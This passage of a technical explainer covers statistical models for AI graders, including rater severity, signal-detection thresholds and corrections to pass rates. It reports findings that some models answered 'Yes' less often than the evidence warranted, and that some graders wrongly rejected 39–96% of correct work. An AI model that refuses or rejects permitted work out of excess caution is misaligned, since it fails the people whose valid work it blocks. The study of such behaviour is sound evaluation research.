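| A rater's own thresholds | A narrow range, or reluctance to use certain scores | Scale |
| Rater-by-criterion | Extra severity on one criterion | Scale if one constant per criterion corrects it, though the cause may be a different reading of the criterion |
| Rater-by-group | Extra severity towards one kind of work | Standard, because it can change the order of work from different groups |
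| Rater-by-work | Persistent disagreement about a single piece of work | Mostly standard, once the model allows for different thresholds |
| Consistency | How closely a rater's scores follow the estimated quality | Unclear, because noise and a different standard both lower it |

Measuring the rater-by-work term requires repeated scores, such as Sunkavalli's three runs per essay. On the Brazilian essays, differences in severity between the AI graders accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, persistent disagreement about particular essays for 14.3%, and noise between runs for 7.8%. Correcting for severity would therefore leave persistent disagreement almost as large as the differences it removed. Some of this disagreement may come from graders compressing the scale by different amounts, which the analysis doesn't separate out.

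A large severity term can also hide a different standard. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) compared three people, GPT-4 and an older kind of AI trained on human-scored answers. All five gave pass-or-fail scores to science teachers' comments on classroom videos. The variance in severity between raters was 0.25 for comments about the students' thinking and 6.34 for comments about how the teacher in the video responded. GPT-4 was the most lenient rater on both tasks, and the older AI was the strictest.

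Under the model, nearly all of this disagreement counts as severity, because the rater-by-video variance on the second task was only 0.13. But Yang and colleagues think the raters interpreted that task's criteria differently. A rater who accepts any mention of the teacher's behaviour as evidence would look lenient. Checking this would require applying a correction that makes the raters' pass rates equal, then seeing whether they still pass different comments.

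### Generalised, hierarchical and signal-detection models

The basic model assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Generalised many-facet models drop this assumption by multiplying quality by a consistency term for each rater. In the pass-or-fail version that Wang and colleagues describe:

log-odds of a pass = consistency × quality − difficulty − severity

Suppose two raters both have a severity of 0, and the criterion has a difficulty of 0. One rater has a consistency of 1 and passes 88% of work with a quality of 2 and 12% of work with a quality of −2. The other has a consistency of 0.3 and passes 65% and 35%. If the work is split equally between the two qualities, each rater passes half of it, so the basic model gives them the same severity and misses the difference in consistency.

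*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) presents a more detailed model, with terms for each rater's thresholds, severity on each criterion, bias towards a single piece of work, and changes over the course of rating. A rater who is unusually harsh on one essay across several criteria would have a large bias towards that essay. The drawback is that the model has many parameters. For a panel of about five raters, Mignemi and colleagues recommend estimating each rater's parameters independently, because so few raters provide little information about raters in general.

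The hierarchical rater model corrects a different fault. The basic model treats every rating as new evidence about the person who did the work. If an AI grader scored one student's essay 100 times, the student's estimated ability would seem very precise, although the student had written only one essay. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, therefore split the model into two levels. The student's ability determines an "ideal rating" for each answer, and each rater then reports that rating with some error:

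P(score k) ∝ exp(−(k − ideal rating − bias)² / (2 × variability²))

A rater with a negative bias is severe. Variability is the typical size of the rater's errors. Extra ratings of one answer make its ideal rating more certain, but they can't make the student's ability more certain than knowing the ideal rating would.

Patz and colleagues fitted the model to mathematics answers by 557 fifth-grade pupils in Florida. On three questions, Rater 16 had a bias of −0.25 and a variability of 0.72, while Rater 13 had a bias of −0.07 and a variability of 0.43. For an answer whose ideal rating is 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, the formula gives Rater 16 a 52% chance of awarding a 3, a 32% chance of a 2 and a 12% chance of a 4. Rater 13 would award a 3 about 87% of the time. The two raters differ much more in reliability than in severity, and the basic model has no term for reliability.

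Patz and colleagues simulated data from the hierarchical model and fitted both models to it. The basic model's 95% intervals contained the true difficulty of only two of the five questions. The hierarchical model's intervals contained all five, as expected, since it had generated the data. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) also found that the hierarchical model consistently did better than a model with no rater terms.

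Patz and colleagues' bias term moves all of a rater's scores in one direction, so it doesn't describe a rater who avoids both extremes. DeCarlo (2010), in *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring*, replaced the rating step with a signal-detection model. In this version, each rater perceives the ideal rating with some error and compares the impression with a personal set of cut-offs:

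P(score k or lower) = F(cut-off_k − discrimination × ideal rating)

F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A severe rater has high cut-offs throughout. A rater who compresses the scale has a very low bottom cut-off and a very high top one. A rater with low discrimination barely distinguishes good work from bad. Unlike the basic model, this model can separate severity, compression and poor discrimination. RDocumentation's *rm.sdt* page describes a free program that fits the model and can estimate separate cut-offs and discrimination for each rater.

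Neither hierarchical model shows whether a rater with large errors is noisy or has a different standard. The ideal rating is also only the raters' consensus, so AI graders that share a mistake will all look accurate if they outnumber the human graders.

### Nine AI graders on a human hate-speech scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied the many-facet Rasch model to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for which 11,143 people answered ten questions about social media comments, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. A Rasch model combines the answers into a single hatefulness score.

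Higher scores here mean more hateful comments, so a rater with low severity flags comments readily, which a content moderator might well call strict.

Sachdeva and Boudol put the AI graders on the human scale by fixing the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from people. They then estimated only the AI graders' severities and thresholds, using 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each. All nine AI graders were less severe than the median person. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52 between capability and severity).

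In a separate analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from only the AI graders' ratings of 5,990 comments. The rank correlation between this scale and the human scale was 0.916. These results might suggest that the AI graders share people's standard and need only a correction for severity.

The interaction terms show that this is only partly true. Of the 90 rater-by-question terms, 30 were statistically significant. On the overall question of whether a comment is hate speech, all nine AI graders were more inclined to answer "yes" than their general severity predicts. They were mostly less inclined to do so on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. One profane comment told an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine AI graders did. About 88% of both groups called a comment about disabled people violent, but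 75% of people considered it genocidal, compared with only one AI grader. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the AI graders read the severe questions more literally and apply the label "hate speech" more broadly.

These differences between questions could still be differences of scale, because a separate constant for each grader on each of the ten questions might correct them. Differences between target groups are harder to explain that way. Of the 126 terms, one for each pairing of the nine graders with the 14 groups, 82 were significant. All nine AI graders flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicts, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily.

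Such differences can change the order of comments. Suppose people's ratings put a comment about gay people at 0.7 logits and one about Muslims at 0.5. If an AI grader is 0.2 logits more severe than usual on the first group and 0.2 less severe on the second, it will rate the first comment as if it were at 0.5 and the second as if it were at 0.7. Two comments three logits apart would keep their order, which helps explain how the rank correlation can be as high as 0.916 for comments that range from supportive to violent.

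The AI graders differ from people in severity, since all nine flag comments more readily overall. They also differ in standards, because they can give different scores to comments that are equally hateful on the human scale, depending on whom the comments target.

The number of significant terms is a poor guide to how large the differences are. With 5,990 comments, even small differences can be significant. The charts mark any term with p < 0.1, and if the counts use the same cut-off, chance alone would produce about nine of the 30 significant terms and 13 of the 82. Tests of all the terms together rule out chance as the whole explanation. But the results don't show whether the AI graders or the people treat the groups unequally, since people's ratings define the scale.

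Ordinary agreement statistics would have hidden some of these problems. On the overall hate-speech question, the AI graders agreed with one another more than people did (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 against 0.66), yet they agreed less with the median person on this question than on any of the other nine. Their alpha for the violence question was also fairly high, at 0.76, although the thresholds between its five answers were disordered, as were those for dehumanisation and genocide. Human ratings can have disordered thresholds too. Researchers had already merged the answers to these three questions into two categories to improve the human scale.

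The estimated severities also depend on the prompt. Reversing the question order made the four least capable models significantly less likely to flag comments, dividing their odds of choosing the more hateful answer by 1.31 to 1.84. Asking the questions one at a time changed MiniMax M2.5's severity from −0.40 to −1.03.

### Summaries that stay hard to grade

Cong and colleagues investigated whether people and AI graders have trouble with the same work once a statistical model has adjusted for severity. They had 17 small open-weight language models score the 1,600 SummEval news summaries on four criteria at temperature 0. They fitted one many-facet model to these scores and another to the scores of eight people. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37.

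Much of the shortfall comes from the choice of raters. The eight human raters were the three experts and five crowdworkers whose scores Narayanan found had little in common. When Cong and colleagues kept only the experts and the seven largest AI graders, the rank correlation between the quality estimates rose from 0.37 to 0.69.

The "residual hardness" of each summary on each criterion was the average size of the raters' residuals, ignoring sign. A case counted as hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median.

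| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for AI graders |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Consistency was much harder for the AI graders, and coherence was harder for people. Cong and colleagues suggest that judging consistency requires checking facts against the article, which may be difficult for language models, while people may apply more varied standards to coherence. The consistency gap grew slightly, to 26 points, when they compared only the experts with the largest AI graders. These were still small models, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and much larger ones may not have the same difficulty.

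In the full panels, the residual hardness of individual cases had a correlation of only 0.15 between people and AI graders. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because noise in an average of eight residuals would lower the correlation even if both groups found the same cases hard. The differences between criteria are more reliable because each percentage covers 1,600 summaries.

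A summary can also count as "hard" when graders agree about it. The model gives each summary a single quality for all four criteria, so a fluent summary with a false claim will produce large residuals even if every grader spots the error and gives it a 1 for consistency. In the human panel, residual hardness closely tracked disagreement between raters, with rank correlations of −0.83 to −0.87 between hardness and a weighted measure of agreement. For the AI graders, the correlations were only −0.37 to −0.62, so some of the cases that count as hard for them may be ones on which they agree.

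A rater-by-criterion term would account for a grader's constant severity on one criterion, such as consistency. When Cong and colleagues added such a term, the residual hardness of people and AI graders was still only weakly related, so severity on particular criteria doesn't explain most of the mismatch.

Cong and colleagues also trained a classifier to find cases that were easy for people but hard for AI graders, using features such as a summary's words, length and number of digits. Given one such case and one other case, it picked the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier is too weak to decide which summaries need a human reader, though it could help prioritize them.

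### Overlap, anchoring and when a shift is enough

Like any paired comparison, a rater model works only if shared work links the raters. The safest design is for everyone to score everything. The alternative is a balanced incomplete design, in which each rater scores only part of the work and each pair of raters shares the same amount. Zhou's *Studies of Extensions of HRM-SDT for Constructed Responses* reports simulations in which estimates of the rater parameters were excellent when everyone scored everything and reasonable with a balanced incomplete design.

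Collecting many ratings of each answer doesn't guarantee that every pair of raters will score many of the same answers. The Florida study collected six ratings of every answer, but in the part where each rater scored a single question at a time, one pair of raters shared 490 answers to a question while another pair shared only 27.

AI graders can usually score every essay, so they can link human raters who have scored none of the same essays. But if raters are linked only through an AI grader, estimates of their severity depend on its standard of quality. If the grader favours long essays and one rater happened to score most of them, that rater will look severe. Having several people score some of the same essays helps with this. Song and colleagues found that a second rating also made estimates of students' proficiency more accurate.

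The analyst must also decide whose ratings define quality. Anchoring to the human scale, as Sachdeva and Boudol did, stops the AI graders from changing that scale, however many there are. But anchoring also treats the human estimates of quality as exact. This is reasonable with 200 ratings per comment but not with two per essay, because regression to the mean would then make the AI grader seem to compress the scale.

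A rater model isn't always worth fitting. If every rater gives every essay one overall score, ranking the graders by the model's severity estimates gives the same order as ranking them by average score. Sunkavalli's twelve graders ranked the same in logits as in points. A simple shift is enough if the grader's infit is close to 1, its thresholds are similar to those of human raters, few scores are near the ends of the scale, and the interactions are too small to matter for the intended use.

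How these checks fail suggests what to do next. A grader whose thresholds are unlike people's needs a rescaling or an uneven correction, while one that is harsh on a single criterion may need only a separate shift for that criterion. An extra term is worth keeping only if it improves predictions of ratings the analyst set aside. If a rater-by-group term passes that test, a separate shift for each group can make the grader's group averages match people's. These shifts won't correct differences in how the grader ranks work within a group, and they require knowing which group each piece of work belongs to.

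## Pass-or-fail graders: threshold, discernment and corrected pass rates

Many AI graders give only two scores, pass and fail. Such a grader has a single threshold, and two rates describe how its verdicts compare with people's. The hit rate, H, is the share of the work people pass that the grader also passes. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the work people fail that the grader passes. Signal-detection theory turns these rates into one number for how well the grader tells good work from bad and another for where its threshold lies. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

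discernment d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. The theory assumes that the quality a grader perceives follows two normal curves of equal width, one for good work and one for bad. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d′. The criterion c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the centres, and a positive c means a strict grader. Papers usually call d′ "sensitivity", but medical statistics uses that word for the hit rate, so "discernment" is less ambiguous.

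Suppose three graders have the following rates.

| Grader | H | F | d′ | c | Agreement with people, half the work good | Agreement, 80% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | +0.51 | 75% | 66% |
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 | 75% | 84% |
| Weak | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.26 | 60% | 66% |

The strict and lenient graders differ only in their thresholds. Lowering the strict grader's threshold by about one standard deviation would give it the lenient grader's rates. Changing the weak grader's threshold would not give it those rates, because it barely distinguishes good work from bad. Yet when 80% of the work is good, the strict and weak graders agree with people equally often.

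The hit rate alone is no more reliable, because the weak grader passes more of the good work than the strict one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that the grader with the higher reported sensitivity can be worse at every threshold. It recommends asking each grader for a score on a scale instead of a pass-or-fail verdict, then applying the same threshold rule to all the scores.

### Why a threshold doesn't reveal its cause

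A sensible threshold depends on how common bad work is and on how much each kind of mistake costs. Passing an item risks a wrong pass, and failing it risks a wrong fail. The expected cost of each is the probability of that mistake multiplied by its cost. By Bayes' rule, passing is the cheaper choice when the item's likelihood ratio, p(item | good) / p(item | bad), is greater than:

β = (share of bad work / share of good work) × (cost of a wrong pass / cost of a wrong fail)

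With two normal curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ times the distance from the midpoint. The best criterion is therefore:

c = ln(β) / d′

For the strict grader, c × d′ is 0.79, so β is 2.2. That is the right threshold for a grader that expects 69% of the work to be bad and counts both mistakes equally. It is also right for one that expects half the work to be bad and treats a wrong pass as 2.2 times as serious as a wrong fail, or one that expects only 20% to be bad and treats a wrong pass as 8.8 times as serious. All three would give the same verdict on every item, so a shifted criterion doesn't show whether the grader has a different rating prior or weighs mistakes differently. The grader also may not be setting its threshold to minimise the weighted total of its mistakes.

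*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, varying the share it told them were AI-written. An ideal judge's log-odds would move by exactly the change in the log prior odds. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, moved by less, while most models with post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, moved by more. Stating the base rate in a prompt can therefore shift a model's threshold, but not by the amount the formula gives.

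### Why low discernment doesn't reveal its cause either

The weak grader's rates could come from noise. A grader that judged a fifth of the answers correctly and passed 62.5% of the rest at random would have a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50. They could also come from a different standard. If 70% of good answers and 50% of bad ones are longer than 200 words, a grader that passes every answer over 200 words has the same rates. The length-based grader's verdicts would be identical on every run, whereas the noisy grader's would change.

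Mistakes in the human labels also lower d′. Suppose a grader is always right, half the work is good, and people mislabel 20% of the good work and 20% of the bad. Measured against their labels, the grader has a hit rate of 0.80, a false-alarm rate of 0.20 and a d′ of 1.68. A second set of human labels would expose this problem, but rerunning the grader would not.

Discernment below zero is more informative. In a pilot test by Laubrock, four commercial models judged whether chat messages came from a person or an AI. Each model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI with every version of the prompt, but their confidence ratings show that they failed for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 rated a random AI message as more AI-like than a random human message 69–90% of the time, depending on the prompt, so a lower threshold would have let it catch many more AI messages. GPT-5.4-mini did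 so only 20–34% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so no threshold would have made its ratings useful as they stood.

Noise moves this figure towards 50% but not below it, and changing the threshold doesn't affect it. A figure reliably below 50% is therefore good evidence that the model weighs some feature of the texts the wrong way round. In the main study of six base models and their post-trained versions, the models' answers often ranked the texts in reverse too. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states separated the same texts well, so the models had the relevant information but their answers didn't use it correctly. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, although it improved the answers on another task, judging whether negated statements are true.

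### Longer work records and stricter overseers

AI graders increasingly check the work of other AI systems, and the work often comes with an account of how the system did it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that a long, confident account made some graders stricter.

The researchers had five models check restaurant recommendations on 19 tasks. Each task set several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The recommended restaurant either met all of them or broke exactly one. When it broke one, the customer reviews shown always included evidence of the breach. The researchers varied only the presentation. The account of the work was missing, short, detailed, or detailed with a claim to have double-checked one requirement, which for flawed recommendations was the one the restaurant broke. The reviews either named the restaurant they described or left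 it unnamed. Each model judged every version three times, which produced 4,551 usable verdicts.

A hit in this study is the rejection of a flawed recommendation, so here a more negative c means a stricter grader. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant, the pooled results were:

| Account of the work | Flawed work rejected | Correct work rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
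| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claimed double check | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Most of the increase came from the three models with open weights. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the longest kind of account, while Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 22% to 30%. In about 60% of wrongful rejections, the model's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Naming the restaurants removed that reason completely and cut Qwen's rate with the longest account from 96% to 65%. Even with the names, its rate rose from 25% as the accounts became more detailed.

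Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the accounts changed the graders' threshold but not their discernment. Their evidence for stricter verdicts is strong, but their evidence about discernment is weaker because the graders caught nearly every flaw. A hit rate of 100% would make z infinite, so the usual correction adds half a hit to the count and one to the number of items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies the same correction to people's attempts to spot AI teammates. Each row of the table is based on about 285 verdicts on flawed work. With that many verdicts, d′ is about 0.8 lower for four misses than for none, which is more than any difference between the rows.

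For Qwen alone, the published figures imply that d′ fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. That fall may be an artefact of the correction, which treats a perfect hit rate as 99.1% when there are 57 verdicts per condition. If d′ had stayed at 2.2, Qwen would have missed only about one flaw in 20,000 under the stricter threshold, and 57 verdicts are too few to distinguish that from a 99.1% hit rate. Telling a stricter threshold from poorer discernment would require a test with flaws that are harder to find, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues propose.

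Whether the stricter threshold is worse depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how much of the work is flawed. Going from no account to a detailed one reduced missed flaws from 1.4% to 0% and raised wrongful rejections from 39% to 60%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that if half the work is flawed, the change is worthwhile only when a missed flaw is at least about 15 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. If 5% of the work is flawed and the error rates are the same, a missed flaw must be at least about 285 times as harmful.

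Resetting a threshold requires graded verdicts, such as confidence scores, that help distinguish wrong decisions from correct ones. Google's Gemma 3 27B reported confidence 15.7 points lower, on a 100-point scale, when it wrongly rejected a recommendation than when it correctly accepted one. Qwen's confidence differed by only half a point, so it would be almost no help in finding Qwen's wrongful rejections.

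### Limits of the two numbers

A model's threshold depends on more than evidence and costs. Dong and colleagues asked 44 open models whether an action was warranted, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. They used a rule to calculate the right answer and the strength of the evidence, then estimated each model's discernment and threshold from how its share of "Yes" answers changed with the evidence. Within model families, discernment generally rose with size. The threshold depended more on the particular model than on size, and two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters had thresholds on opposite sides of neutral. Of the 21 models whose thresholds the test measured well, 18 answered "Yes" less often than the rule warranted.

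Some of that reluctance came from a preference for the word "No". The researchers reversed the questions for 16 models, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. The preference for "No" accounted for most of the apparent caution in four models, but the other twelve were still cautious after the researchers adjusted for it. A pass-or-fail grader may have the same preference, and asking it both "Is this acceptable?" and "Is this unacceptable?" would help to reveal it.

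The criterion also depends on the items in the test. Suppose a grader passes everything with a perceived quality above 0. If good items average 1 and bad ones −1, with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is at the midpoint between the two averages and c is 0. If we replace the bad items with terrible ones that average −3, the midpoint moves to −1 and c becomes +1. The grader looks stricter, although its threshold hasn't moved. Dong and colleagues therefore warn against comparing criteria across ordinary benchmarks. To compare two graders' thresholds, we need their verdicts on the same items.

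Finally, the two curves may not be equally wide. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small models answer 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures. The study used the probability a model gave its own answer as the evidence that the answer was right. In all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature, this evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. By one estimate, the spread for wrong answers was as low as 0.52 times the spread for right ones.

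If the same is true of a grader's evidence, moving the threshold will change d′ as well as c. With a ratio of 0.6, raising the threshold by one standard deviation of the curve for bad work raises d′ by 0.4, although the curves haven't moved. A modest difference in d′ between a very strict grader and a very lenient one is therefore weak evidence that one is more discerning. Graded scores avoid this problem because we can count how often a random good item outscores a random bad one without choosing a threshold.

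Temperature isn't a reliable way to adjust only the threshold either. In Cacioli's experiments, it affected both the criterion and how well the evidence separated right answers from wrong ones, although Cacioli had predicted that only the criterion would move. The separation changed partly because the models wrote different answers at different temperatures. A grader judges the same items at every temperature, but any reasoning it writes before its verdict can change.

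### Correcting a pass rate

People who run a pass-or-fail grader on thousands of answers often care more about the overall pass rate than single verdicts. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to pass rates from AI graders.

Let θ be the share of the work that people would pass. The grader's sensitivity is its hit rate, and its specificity is the share of bad work it fails, or 1 − F. The grader's passes consist of good work that it passes correctly and bad work that it passes by mistake, so its observed pass rate p is:

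p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

These are the equations of Black Box Shift Estimation for two labels. The strict grader has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90. If it passes 35% of a pile, the estimated true rate is 0.25/0.50, or 0.50. If the true rate rises to 0.80, the grader passes 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 50%, and the formula gives 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. The grader's threshold was too high in both cases, but the correction worked because the grader's error rates were the same for both piles.

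The correction estimates the pass rate but doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. It can also give impossible answers. The strict grader passes 10% of bad work, so if it passes only 6% of a pile, the formula gives a negative share of good work. Chance can cause this in a small pile, but in a large one it suggests that the grader's error rates have changed.

The denominator, H − F, is Youden's J. Dividing by J magnifies every error in the other figures, so a less discerning grader gives a less certain estimate. Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad answers to measure a grader's error rates, and the grader then scores a very large set of answers, half of them good. For the strict and lenient graders, J is 0.50 and the 95% interval extends about 11 points on either side of the estimate. For the weak grader, J is 0.20 and the interval extends about 33 points on either side.

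Having people label 200 random answers from the pile would give an interval of about 7 points either side, without any AI grader. For a pile that is half good and a grader equally accurate on good and bad work, the correction gives a narrower interval only if the grader is right more than 85% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and none met this condition. GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark. The correction is more useful when one set of labels can be reused for many piles, but that requires the grader's error rates to stay the same across them.

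### What each correction holds fixed

Two other corrections make different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference takes the grader's pass rate on the new pile and adds the average gap between human and AI verdicts (human minus AI) on the labelled set. It assumes the average gap is the same in the new pile. Calibrated surrogate scores replace each grader score with the average human label of the labelled items that received it, usually estimated by isotonic regression, and average the results over the new pile. This assumes that items with a given score are equally good, on average, in both sets.

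With pass-or-fail verdicts, all three methods fit one formula:

estimate = human pass rate on labelled set + λ × (grader's pass rate on new pile − grader's pass rate on labelled set)

The methods differ in λ. The table shows their estimates when half the items in the strict grader's labelled set were good and the true rate in the new pile is 0.80.

| Method | λ | Estimate if error rates stay fixed | Estimate if sensitivity falls to 0.40 |
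|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 2 (1/J) | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Calibrated scores | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The third column shows label shift, and only the Rogan–Gladen estimate is right. In the last column, the grader passes a smaller share of the good work in the new pile, and all three estimates are far too low.

In the usual design for prediction-powered inference, however, the labelled items are a random sample of the pile whose pass rate we want. The labelled and unlabelled items differ only by chance, so all three methods are right on average and the choice between them depends on precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples, estimates from prediction-powered inference vary less than Rogan–Gladen estimates for any imperfect grader that does better than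 chance. A refined version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With pass-or-fail labels, PPI++ is equivalent in large samples to calibrated scores with a correction for their average error on the labelled set.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had an average width of 0.27–0.30 with PPI++, 0.35–0.44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference and 0.76–0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, the upper end of which covers nearly the full range of possible win rates. By the usual formula, the 41–49 human labels alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide, narrower than any of these averages. The graders, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added little or no information to the labels.

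### The head-to-head test

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared calibrated scores with the Rogan–Gladen correction on 9,999 recorded preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4o mini was the grader, and both methods used the same number of labels. The 95% intervals were ±0.015 with calibrated scores and ±0.136 with Rogan–Gladen at its best threshold. Both methods' intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

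The difference arises because Rogan–Gladen divides by J, which was about 0.41, and uses only a pass or a fail, while calibration keeps the whole range of the grader's scores. Most users should probably expect less than a ninefold advantage. Chen, Lu and colleagues found about a threefold difference on similar data, and in Landesberg and Narayan's own test of label shift, the typical errors without a shift were 0.009 for calibration and 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen.

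In that test, the share of positive labels in the calibration set varied, while the share in the test set stayed at about 0.51. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007. Estimates from calibrated scores were 0.14 too low when the calibration share was 0.30 and 0.14 too high when it was 0.70. A calibration share of 0.30 is 0.21 below the test share, so an error of 0.14 means that calibration removed only about a third of the difference.

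Calibrated scores or PPI++ will be more precise if the labels are a random sample of the work under evaluation. If the labels come from an older set with a different share of good work, Rogan–Gladen is safer, provided that the grader still passes bad work and fails good work at the same rates as it did in the older set.

Landesberg and Narayan check the assumption behind calibrated scores by collecting 50–200 new labels for each model under evaluation. If the human labels differ on average from the calibrated scores by more than chance, they recalibrate or decline to report a pass rate. In their main benchmark, which used GPT-5 in place of human raters, calibration on one model's answers carried over to three other configurations. It failed for a model instructed to be unhelpful, whose calibrated scores were too high by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. It also failed when GPT-4o mini graded its own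 code.

### Reusing one calibration set across models

A common plan is to measure a grader's error rates once, on one model's answers, and apply them to every later model. The last column of the table shows how this can fail. Suppose an old model's true pass rate is 0.50 and a new model's is 0.80, but the strict grader's sensitivity falls by 0.20, to 0.40, on the new model's answers, perhaps because they are unusually short. The corrected rates are 0.50 and 0.48, so the better model appears slightly worse. The new model's corrected rate is too low by its true rate times the fall in sensitivity, divided by J, which is 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.32.

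Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. The study compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology and mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the results were:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
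|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a separate set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a separate set for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the calibration set made the raw error more than twice as large and left the interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. This happened because the grader judged one model's answers better than the other's. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than chance. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, also put the weaker model ahead. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval did not contain the true lead either.

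Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two. In biology, that difference was clearly not zero, so reporting it would have warned readers about the shared correction. In mathematics, the difference could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when the two models were almost exactly equal. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration set.

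One reason is that J can stay the same when the threshold moves. The strict and lenient graders both have a J of 0.50, so a grader that behaves like the lenient one on an old model's answers and like the strict one on a new model's shows no difference in J. But if the new model's true pass rate is 80%, the grader passes only 50% of its answers, and correcting that figure with the error rates from the old model's answers gives an estimate of 20%. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal the change.

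That comparison needs human labels on the new model's answers, which reduces the savings from reuse. With 100 labeled answers, 80 of them good, the estimate of sensitivity is uncertain by about 11 points either way. A 10-point fall in sensitivity could easily go unnoticed, yet it would lower the strict grader's corrected pass rate by 16 points. If the 100 answers were drawn at random, their labels alone would estimate the new model's pass rate to within about 8 points.

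## Probing the grader's rating habits directly

Another way to find out why a grader disagrees with people is to change its instructions or inputs and see whether the disagreement changes. Some changes, such as stating how common good answers are or switching to a different scale, give the grader no information about what people value. If one of these brings its scores into line with people's, the cause was probably a rating habit. If only examples of human-scored work help, the grader was probably missing a convention, such as forgiving spelling mistakes in learners' essays.

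Bayes' rule predicts how much a stated base rate should change a grader's log-odds. Telling the earlier grader with a prior of 20% that half the answers are good should raise its log-odds by 1.39 on every answer. Laubrock's experiments suggest that the real change may be larger or smaller, but a roughly equal change on every answer would still suggest a change in the prior.

### Reading the prior from score probabilities

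A language model assigns a probability to every next word or number. If the software shows these probabilities, we can see how likely the grader was to give each score, not just the score it gave. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, picked the better of two answers more often than taking the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

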